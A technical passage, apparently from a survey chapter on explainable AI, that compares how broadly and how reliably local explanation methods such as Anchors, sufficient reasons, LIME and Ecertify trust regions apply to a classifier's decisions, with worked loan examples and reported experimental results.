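Anchors has most difficulty near the model's decision boundary, where a small change to the input can reverse the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from the Adult dataset in which the model gives a married blue-collar worker only a 0.57 probability of a high income. The anchor has nine conditions, including age, education, race and country, for a record with 12 features. It correctly shows that almost any change would alter the prediction, but it applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases because it shows which features push the prediction up or down, although the reader still won't know how widely it applies.

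Numerical features can also make rules narrow. A condition that requires a credit score of exactly 630 excludes someone with 631. Implementations therefore sort values into bins first, so that each condition covers a whole bin. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (2023) proposes a different way to find box-shaped regions around a data point. It notes that binning widens the rules, but that there is no established way to choose the bins and the search cannot adjust them as it runs.

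Bins that are too wide can also make the precision threshold unreachable. Suppose one bin runs from 600 to 680 and the model changes its decision at 650. Even a rule that fixes every feature to our applicant's bin will include people on both sides of 650. There may therefore be no valid rule made of bins, even though a rule that matched the record exactly would be valid. If no rule passes the test, Alibi returns the one with the highest coverage among those that failed, so users should check whether the reported precision is above the threshold.

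At the other extreme, the search may return a rule with no conditions. If a model accepts 97% of all applicants, "the model accepts" is right 97% of the time, and the search selects the empty rule because its coverage is 100%. According to Alibi's documentation, this is typical of very imbalanced data. The result is accurate but gives an accepted applicant no reason for the decision. Very broad rules can still be revealing. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a system that answers questions about a photograph of a dog, and one anchor was the single word "What". The system answered "dog" even to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

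For text and images, coverage may depend more on how the copies are made than on the model or real data. One of Alibi's text settings gives each word a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder. If the replacements are independent, every one-word rule has a coverage of about 50%, every two-word rule about 25% and every four-word rule about 6%, however common the words are in real reviews. Alibi can also replace words with similar ones or with a language model's suggestions, which may give the same rule a different coverage.

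With images, the altered copies are often scenes that nobody would submit to the classifier. To explain why a neural network classified a photograph as a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some parts of the dog and laid other pictures over the rest. The network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence for some of these composites, including a dog underwater and a dog with a human body, so it relies on less of the dog than a person would expect.

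### The exceptions that remain

Because a rule with 95% precision has exceptions, two rules can contradict each other. For the same applicant, one anchor may predict that the model rejects and another that it accepts. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, given each rule's high precision, but left open how to find such conflicts.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated the 2018 set-up with the same three datasets and four kinds of model. They generated anchors for the whole validation set and used a logic solver to look for conflicts, which are pairs of rules that make opposite predictions but can both apply to the same input. They found conflicts in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. Among pairs of rules with opposite predictions, the share in conflict ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest on the prison records,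 to 9.38%, for a logistic regression on the loans. Every combination also produced very long rules, the longest having between 12 and 17 conditions.

These percentages refer to pairs of rules, and a pair counts as a conflict even if no real person meets both sets of conditions. The number of people affected has an upper limit. Everyone to whom two opposite rules apply is an exception to one of them, so for rules $A$ and $B$ measured on the same population,

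$$\mathrm{cov}(A\wedge B)\ \le\ \big(1-\mathrm{prec}(A)\big)\,\mathrm{cov}(A)+\big(1-\mathrm{prec}(B)\big)\,\mathrm{cov}(B).$$

If a rejection rule covers 120 of the 1,000 applicants, an acceptance rule covers 200, and both have a precision of 95%, they can share at most 6 + 10 = 16 applicants, because each shared applicant must be an exception to one of the rules. Conflicts between two precise rules therefore affect few cases, even when many pairs of rules conflict. When a conflict occurs, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user, investigating the case and perhaps raising the precision threshold, which usually lowers coverage.

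The exceptions also limit what a reader can conclude with certainty. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (version dated November 2026) considers a reader who knows that the model is a decision tree but not how deep it is. The reader receives an anchor with a precision below 100% and a list of new applicants. The paper proves that the anchor rules out no combination of predictions for that list. A deep enough tree can put each applicant in a tiny box of their own, give each any prediction, and still have the stated precision overall. If the precision is exactly 100%, or if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, the anchor does rule out some combinations.

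This result concerns certainty, which most uses of a rule don't require. If the new applicants are a random sample of the population in which the precision holds, the model will agree with the rule for about 95% of those who meet its conditions. But the reader can't be sure that any particular applicant isn't one of the exceptions. The paper leaves to future work conclusions that hold only with high probability. Methods that guarantee 100% precision by logical proof avoid the problem, but usually produce narrower rules.

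### Later comparisons

In the earlier farm worker example, raising the threshold removed most of the rule's coverage. *ReasonX* (2026) measures the average effect of raising it over 100 test cases from Adult, and compares Anchors with its own method. That method fits one small decision tree to imitate the whole model, then explains a case by the conditions on its path through the tree. The figures below are for a tree with at most three levels of conditions, which agreed with the model in 92% of cases. The last column counts a missing rule as zero coverage.

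| Method | Threshold | Cases that get a rule | Precision | Coverage | Coverage over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 88.7% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Anchors | 0.90 | 100% | 89.3% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 93.0% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| ReasonX | 0.80 | 81% | 96.4% | 60.7% | 49.2% |
| ReasonX | 0.90 | 76% | 97.4% | 64.5% | 49.0% |
| ReasonX | 0.95 | 70% | 97.9% | 69.4% | 48.6% |

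For Anchors, the stricter threshold raised precision by about four points and cut coverage by a quarter. For ReasonX, coverage rises along with precision only if we leave out the cases for which it gives no rule. It gives none when the small tree's confidence in a case is below the threshold, so a higher threshold excludes more cases.

Its rules are still much broader on average than the anchors, and also more precise. The Adult dataset suits this approach because a tree with at most eight leaves can approximate the model well, and with so few leaves, most people fall into a large leaf. The cases without a rule are probably difficult ones, for which Anchors would return a long and narrow rule.

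*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) compares rule explainers on 14 datasets, although Anchors ran out of memory on one. Anchors did well on single decision trees and random forests, where its rules averaged one to five conditions and covered up to 61% of cases. On models built with LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, its rules had 15 to 142 conditions and covered 1% to 5% of cases on 12 of the 13 datasets. Takemura and Inoue's own method takes rules from the branches of the model's trees and uses a solver to choose among them. Its rules for the LightGBM models had five conditions or fewer and covered 21% to 79% of cases, but their precision fell as low as 72%.

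The difference is largest for a dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, where Anchors covered 61% of cases when explaining a random forest and 1% when explaining the LightGBM model. Takemura and Inoue measured coverage on samples of 100 validation records, so 1% probably means the rule fitted only the record it explained. They suggest that the precision requirement made the rules so specific.

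That can't be the whole explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues also explained boosted trees at 95% precision, and they found an average coverage of 9.7% on Adult, where Takemura and Inoue found 1%. How the data was encoded may have contributed. One dataset describes cars by six categorical features, yet its anchors averaged 20 conditions, which suggests that each category had become a separate yes-or-no feature. A search that adds one condition at a time then needs many steps to express something simple.

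Other recent work keeps the rules much as they were but finds them faster. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation when Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, judged the sentiment of film reviews. Their method stores the broad, imprecise rules that appear partway through a search. For a new review, it retrieves the rule of a similar one, swaps in the closest matching words, such as "nice" for "best", and continues the search from there.

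This cut the time to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. The average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words, and coverage fell from 10% to 9%. The loss was larger in a test with Gemma 2 2B, a smaller language model, on another set of film reviews, where coverage fell from 17% to 13%. Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to stored rules that fit the new text poorly, so that the search has to add words to restore precision. A user can require a closer match before reusing a rule, but the method then takes longer to build a useful store.

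## Widening a rule while keeping it correct

Unlike Anchors, some methods prove that a rule has no exceptions. The basic rules they produce cover very few cases, and researchers have looked for ways to widen them while still proving them correct.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of feature conditions that guarantees the model's prediction whatever the other features are. In the basic form, each condition fixes a feature at the value it has in the data point $x$. For a set of features $S$ and an input space $\mathbb{F}$, the guarantee is

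$$\text{for every } z\in\mathbb{F}:\quad \big(z_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S\big)\;\Rightarrow\; f(z)=f(x).$$

Listing every feature always satisfies this, so the definition also requires that dropping any condition would break the guarantee.

Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone whose credit score is at most 560 plus 10 points for every $1,000 of the loan. Our applicant has a score of 630 and wants $15,000, for which the limit is 710, so the model rejects the application. The file also lists income, which the model doesn't use. To find a sufficient reason for the rejection, a program starts with all three features and tries to drop each in turn. After each attempt, a solver (software that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities) looks for a counterexample, which is an applicant who meets the remaining conditions but is accepted. When income can vary, the solver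 finds none, so the program drops income. When the score can vary, it finds an applicant with a score of 800 who wants $15,000, so the program keeps the score. When the loan can vary, it finds an applicant with a score of 630 who wants $2,000, so the program keeps the loan too. The sufficient reason is therefore "credit score = 630 and loan = $15,000".

The same procedure works for small neural networks. Rocha Filho and colleagues write each neuron as a few linear constraints plus a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active, then use the solver to look for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different prediction. If no such input exists, the rule is correct.

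A rule that requires exact feature values covers almost no cases when features are continuous, because exact values rarely recur. Rocha Filho and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation that applies to patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old. It would be more informative to know that the explanation also holds for patients who are 175 to 185 cm tall and 50 to 60 years old.

### Widening one interval at a time

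In 2023, Izza and colleagues proposed finding such ranges by a method they call inflating the explanation. The program raises the upper limit of one feature by a small step and uses the solver to check whether the prediction could now change. It repeats this until the prediction could change, and then returns to the last safe value. Next, it lowers the lower limit in the same way and moves on to the next feature, keeping the ranges it has already found.

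The step size affects both the final limit and the number of checks. With the loan fixed at $15,000 and steps of 25 points, the score limit rises to 655, 680 and 705. The solver then finds a counterexample at 730, so the final limit is 705, five points below the true limit of 710. Steps of 100 points fail immediately and leave the limit at 630. Steps of one point reach 710 but take 81 checks.

Onestep, the first of two methods by Rocha Filho and colleagues, finds each limit directly instead of in steps. It uses the solver to find the lowest score above 630 at which the prediction could change, then sets the limit just below that value. Each limit requires solving one optimization problem, which is harder than a simple check.

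The order of the features still affects the result. If Onestep widens the score range first, its upper limit rises to 710. At that score, any loan below $15,000 could lead to an acceptance, so the loan's lower limit can't move. If Onestep widens the loan range first, the loan's lower limit falls to $7,000 and the score's upper limit stays at 630.

The second method, Twostep, makes two passes. The first pass finds how far each feature's range can extend from the original value, but widens the range by only a fraction $p$ of that distance. The second pass widens every range as far as possible. With $p=0.5$ and the score widened first, the first pass gives a score of at most 670 and a loan of at least $13,000. The second pass raises the score limit to 690 and leaves the loan limit unchanged. The table compares the three rules, assuming that scores from 300 to 850 and loans from $1,000 to $40,000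 are all equally likely.

| Method | Rule for rejection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Onestep, score first | score at most 710, loan at least $15,000 | 48% |
| Onestep, loan first | score at most 630, loan at least $7,000 | 51% |
| Twostep, score first | score at most 690, loan at least $13,000 | 49% |

All three rules are correct, and no interval in any of them can be widened without narrowing another or making the rule incorrect. Only the Twostep rule covers an applicant with a score of 680 who wants $14,000, and only the loan-first rule covers one with a score of 600 who wants $8,000. Which rule covers the most real applicants depends on their scores and the amounts they want. The model rejects 82% of all combinations of score and loan amount, but its boundary is a slanted line that no rule made of separate intervals can follow. The loan-first rule is the largest correct rule of that kind.

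### What Onestep and Twostep achieved

Rocha Filho and colleagues tested both methods on 12 datasets with between four and 34 features. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer on a quarter of the records, then explained the predictions for the rest. They report that Twostep covers up to 72.60% more records than Onestep while taking 55.65% longer. Both figures come from a single case, the neural network for a dataset of 214 pieces of glass. The average rule there covered 1.46 pieces (0.7%) with Onestep and 2.52 (1.2%) with Twostep. These counts include the piece being explained. Without it, the average rises from 0.46 to 1.52, which is a larger relative gain but still only about one more piece.

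The table shows this result beside four others, all with $p=0.25$.

| Dataset and model | Records | Coverage, Onestep | Coverage, Twostep | Change in records covered | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, neural network | 214 | 0.7% | 1.2% | +73% | +56% |
| Banknotes, linear | 1,372 | 2.6% | 3.6% | +38% | +35% |
| Diabetes, linear | 768 | 1.6% | 2.0% | +29% | +38% |
| Student knowledge, linear | 403 | 9.5% | 9.4% | −1% | +28% |
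| Ionosphere, neural network | 351 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% | +107% |

The added time is small in absolute terms. On the glass data, an explanation took 0.52 seconds instead of 0.34. The largest increase, 156%, was on the ionosphere data with $p=0.75$, where the average rose from 1.9 to 4.9 seconds. Having many features is a more serious problem. For the neural networks on the five datasets with 13 or more features, the average rule from either method covered between 1.00 and 1.07 records.

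On the ionosphere data, Twostep never covered more real records than Onestep for the neural network, but it covered more altered copies in 22 cases. Across all 12 datasets and both kinds of model, Twostep improved coverage of the copies more often than it reduced it. But for the linear model of student knowledge, it covered more real records than Onestep in 60 cases and fewer in 89.

A point has to fall inside every interval of a rule, so one very tight interval can exclude most of the data however wide the others are. Narrowing a wide interval can therefore increase coverage if it allows tighter ones to widen. In one explanation of an iris flower, Onestep allowed sepal widths from 2.51 to 4.40 cm, which kept the upper limits for petal length and petal width at the flower's own values, 1.40 and 0.30 cm. Twostep raised the lower limit for sepal width to 2.84 cm, which let the petal limits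 rise to 1.73 and 0.38 cm, and the rule covered 13 flowers instead of eight. Across explanations of the linear iris model, Twostep's intervals were slightly narrower on average than Onestep's, but coverage was 15% higher.

Rocha Filho and colleagues did not run the 2023 method. They treat Onestep as an improved version of it and infer that Twostep beats both. That is plausible, but the 2023 method may sometimes cover more cases than Onestep, because it stops short on the first feature and so leaves more room to widen the later ones, as Twostep does on purpose. Onestep and Twostep both start from a single sufficient reason, so they can miss a broader rule that uses different features.

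### When some inputs are impossible

The proofs so far cover every combination of feature values, including ones that can't occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study what changes when we know which inputs are possible. More rules become correct, because a rule no longer has to hold for impossible inputs, but some of these rules are redundant.

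Their example is a model that gives a positive prediction to anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. A pregnant woman has two sufficient reasons, "is a woman" and "is pregnant". If only women can be pregnant, the first reason covers everyone the second does, so the second is redundant.

A reason can even include a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model accepts everyone without a mortgage, and only homeowners have mortgages. "Owns no home" then guarantees acceptance, although the model never uses home ownership. "Has no mortgage" covers the same people plus homeowners who have paid off their loans.

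Cooper and Amgoud therefore keep a reason only if no other correct reason covers strictly more possible inputs. With $\mathrm{Cov}(E)$ for the set of possible inputs that satisfy reason $E$, they discard $E$ whenever there is a correct reason $E'$ for the same data point with

$$\mathrm{Cov}(E)\subsetneq \mathrm{Cov}(E').$$

This can remove a very large number of explanations. Suppose a form has 20 yes-or-no questions and a summary field that is "yes" when at least ten answers are "yes", and the model uses only the summary field. If somebody answers "yes" to every question, any ten of those answers form a sufficient reason, and there are 184,756 such sets. The summary field alone covers everyone covered by any of these sets, so it is the only reason left.

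The test compares which cases the rules cover, not how many. *Coverage Reasons*, part of the documentation for PyXAI, a software library that explains tree-based models, gives the example of a model that accepts loan applicants who earn more than $20,000 or have a permanent job. For an applicant who earns $33,000 and has a permanent job, the trees supply three sufficient reasons: income above $20,000, income above $30,000, and the permanent job. The test removes the $30,000 condition because the $20,000 condition covers all the same people and more. It keeps the other two, even if one covers ten times as many applicants, because each covers some people the other does not. The library returns one of them, depending on the order in which it processes the features.

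### Whole space, sample or small neighbourhood

A guarantee over the whole input space holds for every input, including those that could never occur, but it is the hardest to obtain. For general models, no known method can check even one rule in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Proving that no other correct rule covers strictly more is harder still. There are two common ways to weaken the guarantee.

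| Guarantee holds for | Effect on coverage | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | Rules need many conditions or tight intervals | Hard in general, and the solver needs the model's internals |
| Every record in a sample | Rules can be broader, but may have exceptions outside the sample | Polynomial time, using only the model's predictions |
| Every input in a small neighbourhood | Fewer named conditions, but the rule applies only to near-copies | Usually easier than the whole space, but still needs a solver or verifier |

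For a sample of 10,000 records with 20 features, Cooper and Amgoud's bounds imply roughly 200,000 comparisons to check a rule and four million to find one. Finding a rule that no other correct rule strictly contains takes up to about 40 billion comparisons.

The sample may lack the records that would expose a rule's errors. Cooper and Amgoud use a model with four yes-or-no features that returns 1 if the first two are both 1 or the last two are both 1. In their sample of six inputs, the second feature is 1 whenever the first is, so the rule "if the first feature is 1, the model returns 1" is always correct in the sample. This rule covers eight of the 16 possible inputs, twice as many as the correct rule that requires the first two features to be 1, but it is right for only five of those eight.

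Sample-based rules can also contradict each other. If the sample contains mice and eagles but no platypus, "milks its young" may explain why a mouse is a mammal and "lays eggs" why an eagle is not. A platypus satisfies both rules, so they imply opposite predictions for it. Two rules that hold over the whole space cannot conflict this way, because an animal that satisfied both would need two different predictions.

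With a small neighbourhood, each feature that the rule doesn't name may change only a little. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, compared small and large neighbourhoods on a heart-disease dataset with 13 features. Their model adds up the outputs of small neural networks, each using one feature or a pair. When continuous measurements could move by at most 0.1 standard deviations, the method had to fix 29.1% of the features, or about four, and took 130.5 seconds on average. When these measurements could take any value in the training data's range, it had to fix 61.2%, or about eight, and took 303.0 seconds.

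The rule with four features looks more general, but it has the hidden condition that every other continuous measurement must stay within 0.1 standard deviations of the original patient's. If the original patient's values are average, about 8% of patients are that close on one normally distributed measurement, and about 0.004% are that close on four independent ones. Refaeli and colleagues report the number of fixed features, not coverage, so their percentages shouldn't be read as a measure of generality.

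If the model's internals are unavailable, one can instead test randomly chosen points and accept a small share of exceptions. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) search for a box (one interval per feature) in which an explanation is correct for at least 99% of the volume, with 99% confidence. They developed the search mainly for local surrogates, but it also works for a rule that predicts a class. A single test of a finished box needs 459 random points, and the explanation must be correct at all of them, since $0.99^{459}<0.01$.

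Testing a box is cheap, but finding the largest one is not. Havasi and colleagues prove that, with $D$ features, the number of model evaluations needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as

$$\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2\rfloor},$$

which is 252 for ten features, 184,756 for 20 and about 155 million for 30. Their own method therefore settles for a large box. It finds boxes for small groups of features and merges them, using the smaller boxes to limit the search. Even the largest box covers only a tiny part of the space when there are between ten and 30 features. The 99% also refers to volume, so the rule could be wrong more often for real data points if they cluster in the bad 1%.

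### Short rules and general rules

Dropping a condition from a rule can only widen it, but the shortest correct rule is not always the widest. A shorter rule is certain to be at least as wide as a longer one only when it is made by dropping conditions from it. "Income above $500,000" has one condition but probably covers fewer applicants than "score above 600 and loan below $20,000", which has two. In the PyXAI example, "income above $20,000" and "income above $30,000" are equally short but differ in coverage.

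A most general rule may need many more conditions than a minimal one. For a random forest of 100 trees trained on Australian credit applications, the PyXAI library returned a rule with 473 threshold conditions. Most of these overlap, and the library condenses them into nine conditions, such as a range from 4.5 to 18.5 for one feature.

*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper by Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, provides a direct comparison. Its method, CovAXp, looks for short rules that are correct on a sample, meaning that every record with a different prediction fails at least one of the rule's conditions. CovAXp first tries the features that exclude the most such records, slightly preferring features whose values are common among records with the same prediction. It also ensures that the finished rule has no unnecessary conditions.

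The experiment used random forests for 35 datasets, with ten cases from each. It left out cases where a competing method ran out of time or memory. FastAXp, in the table, is an earlier method that quickly finds a rule with no unnecessary conditions but doesn't try to make it short.

| Method | Average number of conditions | Records with the same prediction that the rule covers | Records with another prediction that it excludes | Average time |
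|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest correct rule | 2.36 | 10% | 100% | 1.36 s |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 13% | 100% | 0.11 s |
| FastAXp | 3.44 | 5% | 100% | 0.15 s |
| Anchors | 4.16 | 26% | 96% | 62.0 s |

CovAXp's rules were slightly longer than the shortest ones but covered more records. Anchors had the highest coverage and the longest rules on average, although a few very long rules (up to 54 conditions) raised that average. Anchors' rules also have exceptions, which is the trade-off for their higher coverage.

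By default, CovAXp accepts no false positives, which are records that meet the rule's conditions but get a different prediction. Users can relax this requirement. When Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues required the rules to exclude only 96% of the records with another prediction, the average rule was shorter than the shortest correct rule on 28 of 34 datasets. They report the length of these relaxed rules but not their coverage.

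A rule that excludes 96% of other records can still have low precision when the prediction is rare. Suppose a model rejects 100 of 1,000 applicants, and a relaxed rule for rejection covers 13 of those 100. If the rule also covers 4% of the 900 accepted applicants, which is 36 people, its precision is 13/49, or 27%. Precision therefore needs a separate check when the relaxed setting is used for a rare prediction.

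### Regions that are both sufficient and necessary

A correct rule can still leave out most of the cases with the same prediction. In the loan example, the loan-first rule is never wrong, but the model also rejects 63% of the combinations outside it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region $A$ of inputs that produces a chosen range of outputs $B$, and outside which the model rarely produces such outputs. They score a region by

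$$\Pr\big(f(X)\in B\mid X\in A\big)\times\Pr\big(f(X)\notin B\mid X\notin A\big).$$

The first factor measures sufficiency and corresponds to precision, while the second measures necessity. If all combinations are equally likely, the loan-first rule scores $1\times 0.37=0.37$. A region bounded by the model's slanted line would score 1.

The method allows curved boundaries, defined by a quadratic equation, and adjusts them to raise the score on training records. On test data, it scored 0.988 for mushrooms (compared with 0.966 for the best of 17 other methods), 0.982 for loan delinquency (0.881), 0.950 for phishing websites (0.893) and 0.750 for German credit applications (0.720). These scores are estimates, so they don't prove that the regions have no exceptions. Training took almost 12 minutes on the phishing data, but checking whether a new record lies in the region takes a fraction of a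 millisecond.

A high score doesn't always mean that the region covers most of the relevant cases. Suppose the region contains 10% of all applicants and both factors are 0.9, for a score of 0.81. Then 9% of all applicants are inside the region and have an output in $B$, while another 9% are outside it and also have an output in $B$. The region therefore covers only half of the cases it is supposed to describe.

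Chen and colleagues learn one region for a kind of output, such as a confident prediction of good credit, whereas a sufficient reason starts from one applicant. An applicant who gets that prediction may still fall outside the region, and would then have no explanation. The curved boundary is also harder to use by hand. A quadratic equation with 20 features can have 231 coefficients, so a reader may need a computer to check whether the explanation applies, although the method tries to leave out irrelevant features.

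## Measuring the neighbourhood in which a simple local model holds

A linear surrogate, unlike a rule, has no conditions that specify which cases it covers. Before measuring its generality, we therefore have to attach a region to it or choose the cases in some other way.

### A region and a simple model

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region containing the data point $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple model meant to imitate the complicated model $f$ inside that region. An anchor for numerical features fits this definition well. Its region is a box with one interval per feature, and its simple model returns the same prediction everywhere in the box. Explanations that use the model's gradient (how quickly the output changes with each feature) fit less well. They supply a linear model, and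 the region can be a ball around the point, but the radius is usually unspecified. Shapley values don't fit, because it is unclear which region they describe.

The definition leads to two measurements. Local loss is the probability that the simple model is wrong about a random point in the region, and local mass is the probability that a random point falls in the region at all:

$$L(x)=\Pr\big(g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\big), \qquad \Lambda(x)=\Pr\big(x'\in R_x\big),$$

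where $x'$ is a random draw from the reference population. If we say that the explanation applies to every point in the region, local mass is its coverage, and one minus the local loss is its precision. The formula for local loss assumes yes-or-no predictions. For a risk estimate, we can count errors above a chosen tolerance instead. The surrogate in the earlier example applied to 80 of 1,000 applicants and was accurate for 68 of them, so its local mass is 0.08 and its local loss is 0.15.

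As with rules, a region is useless if it is as small or as large as possible. A region of one point covers no other case, and a region of every input requires the simple model to replace the complicated one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no ideal value between these extremes, so they treat local mass as a property of an explanation rather than a score.

### Why a kernel width is not a boundary

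LIME's kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight of the altered copies falls off with distance. A copy at distance $\sigma$ gets 37% of the weight of an exact copy, and one at $2\sigma$ gets 2%. But $\sigma$ doesn't measure how far the surrogate stays accurate, because the user chooses it before the fit and LIME doesn't check the surrogate's accuracy at that distance.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.80 for every credit score below 650 and 0.20 for every higher score. We explain its prediction for a score of 630 using copies spread evenly over the range of scores. With a kernel width of $\sigma=5$, almost all the weight falls on copies below 650, so the surrogate is a flat line at 0.80. It is correct for every score from 300 to 649, which is 330 points below 630 and 19 above it, well beyond the kernel width. With $\sigma=50$, the surrogate is a sloping line that gives about 0.57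 at a score of 640, where the model gives 0.80, so it is wrong only 10 points from the case, well within the kernel width.

The second surrogate is wrong even about the applicant it is supposed to explain, with an estimate of about 0.63. This is a general weakness of LIME, because its procedure doesn't require the surrogate to match the model's output at the explained point. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) reports that LIME systematically failed to do so, and the methods it proposes require an exact match.

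Researchers usually check a surrogate's accuracy in a neighbourhood they have chosen in advance. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) computes the typical error over 50,000 generated points within a set radius. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and negative if the surrogate does worse than a constant prediction. Such scores can show which of two surrogates fits that neighbourhood better, but not how far from the explained case either one stays accurate.

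An average can also hide errors close to the explained point. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of the generated points were farther out, where the surrogate happened to agree better with the model. This imbalance is hard to avoid with many features. In the distribution that Koriche and colleagues use for yes-or-no features, each additional change to a copy divides its probability by $e^{\sigma}$, so a larger $\sigma$ here means a tighter neighbourhood. With 20 features and $\sigma=1$, copies differ from the original in 5.4 features on average, and only 0.2% are identical to it.

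### Searching for the largest region that passes a test

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, measure how far an existing explanation extends. Their method, Ecertify, needs only the model's outputs and an explanation that can be applied to other points. It defines fidelity at a point $z$ as

$$\mathrm{fid}(z)=1-|f(z)-g_x(z)|.$$

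If the model predicts a risk of 0.74 and the surrogate predicts 0.70, the fidelity is 0.96. The trust region is the largest cube around $x$ in which fidelity never drops below a threshold $\theta$. In a cube, every feature can move by the same distance $w$, the half-width, in either direction, so the features need a common scale. Because they share one half-width, the feature for which the surrogate fails soonest limits how far all the others can move.

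Ecertify tests a cube by sampling points from it, and the cube passes if all the points pass. The search doubles the cube's width until a cube fails. After that, it tries a half-width midway between those of the largest cube that has passed and the smallest that has failed. For example, suppose the true limit is 0.33 and the search starts at 0.1. The cubes with half-widths of 0.1 and 0.2 pass, 0.4 fails, 0.3 passes, 0.35 fails and 0.325 passes, so a search with six tests would report 0.325. To save queries, each test samples only the part of the new cube outside the last cube to pass.

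The difficulty is in finding the points where the surrogate fails. Ecertify has three sampling strategies:

- Uniform sampling spreads the points evenly over the region.
- Incremental sampling picks random centres and samples a small cloud of points around each. Every round doubles the number of centres and halves the number of points per cloud.
- Adaptive sampling also uses clouds, but it repeatedly drops the half of the centres where the worst fidelity was highest and samples more densely around the rest.

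Dhurandhar and colleagues recommend uniform sampling for up to about 100 features, incremental sampling for about 1,000 and adaptive sampling for tens of thousands.

A cube can pass because the sample missed its worst point. Let $m$ be the lowest fidelity in the cube and $\hat m$ the lowest that the search found. For $Q$ uniform samples from a region,

$$\Pr\big(\hat m-m\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-e^{-Q\,F(m+\varepsilon)},$$

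where $F(v)$ is the share of the region with a fidelity of $v$ or less. If the true minimum is below the threshold by at least $\varepsilon$, the cube passes by mistake with a probability of at most $e^{-Q\,F(m+\varepsilon)}$. A cube that really meets the threshold always passes. If the minimum is below the threshold by less than $\varepsilon$, the bound promises nothing.

How reassuring this is depends on $F$. If the low-fidelity points fill 1% of the region, 1,000 samples will miss them all less than once in 22,000 attempts. If they fill a millionth of it, 1,000 samples have only about a 0.1% chance of including any. $F$ is unknown in practice, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they have sampled. The 459-point test of Havasi and colleagues doesn't require this estimate, but it guarantees only that an explanation is correct in 99% of a box.

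If we know a limit on how fast the model's output can change, we can guarantee that the surrogate is accurate in part of the region without querying the model there. Suppose the surrogate is exact at $x$, its weight vector has length $a$, and the model's output changes by at most $l$ per unit of distance. The surrogate's error at distance $r$ from $x$ is then at most $(a+l)\,r$. With $a=0.75$, $l=1$ and an allowed error of 0.25, the surrogate is accurate enough at every point within 0.14 of $x$.

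### How well Ecertify works

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial model for which they knew the correct answer. Near the explained point, the model's output rises by 1 for each unit of any feature, while the surrogate's rises by 0.75. The error is therefore a quarter of the sum of the features. With $d$ features and a cube of half-width $w$, it peaks at $dw/4$ in a corner of the cube. A threshold of 0.75 allows an error of 0.25, so the true half-width is $1/d$.

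The table gives the average half-width over ten runs. The number of queries is the maximum per cube, and each run tests up to ten cubes.

| Features | True half-width | Queries per cube | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.037 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
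| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

With 10,000 queries per cube, the answers are close to the true values. The strategies took between 0.6 and 14 seconds for 1,000 features, compared with 289 seconds for an optimization toolbox adapted to the same task. But a small error in the half-width can produce a large error in volume. In ten dimensions, a cube with a half-width of 0.117 has nearly five times the volume of the correct one.

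The experiments on real models used five typical cases from each of two image datasets and two tables of records. To apply a SHAP explanation to other points, the experimenters treated the contributions as the weights of a linear model. LIME's trust regions were usually much wider than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at the explained point but loses accuracy sooner as points get farther away, while LIME may be slightly wrong at the explained point and still stay above the fidelity threshold over a larger area. In one case from a dataset of home-equity credit applications, LIME's fidelity was 0.87 at the applicant's own point, and its trust region was wider than SHAP's. In another, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the applicant's own point, so it had no trust region, while SHAP had one.

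A fidelity threshold of 0.75 allows the surrogate to put an applicant's risk at 0.46 when the model puts it at 0.70, which would turn a rejection into an acceptance if the cut-off is 0.50. A stricter threshold would shrink every region, and would probably shrink LIME's more because its surrogate already uses part of the allowed error at the explained point.

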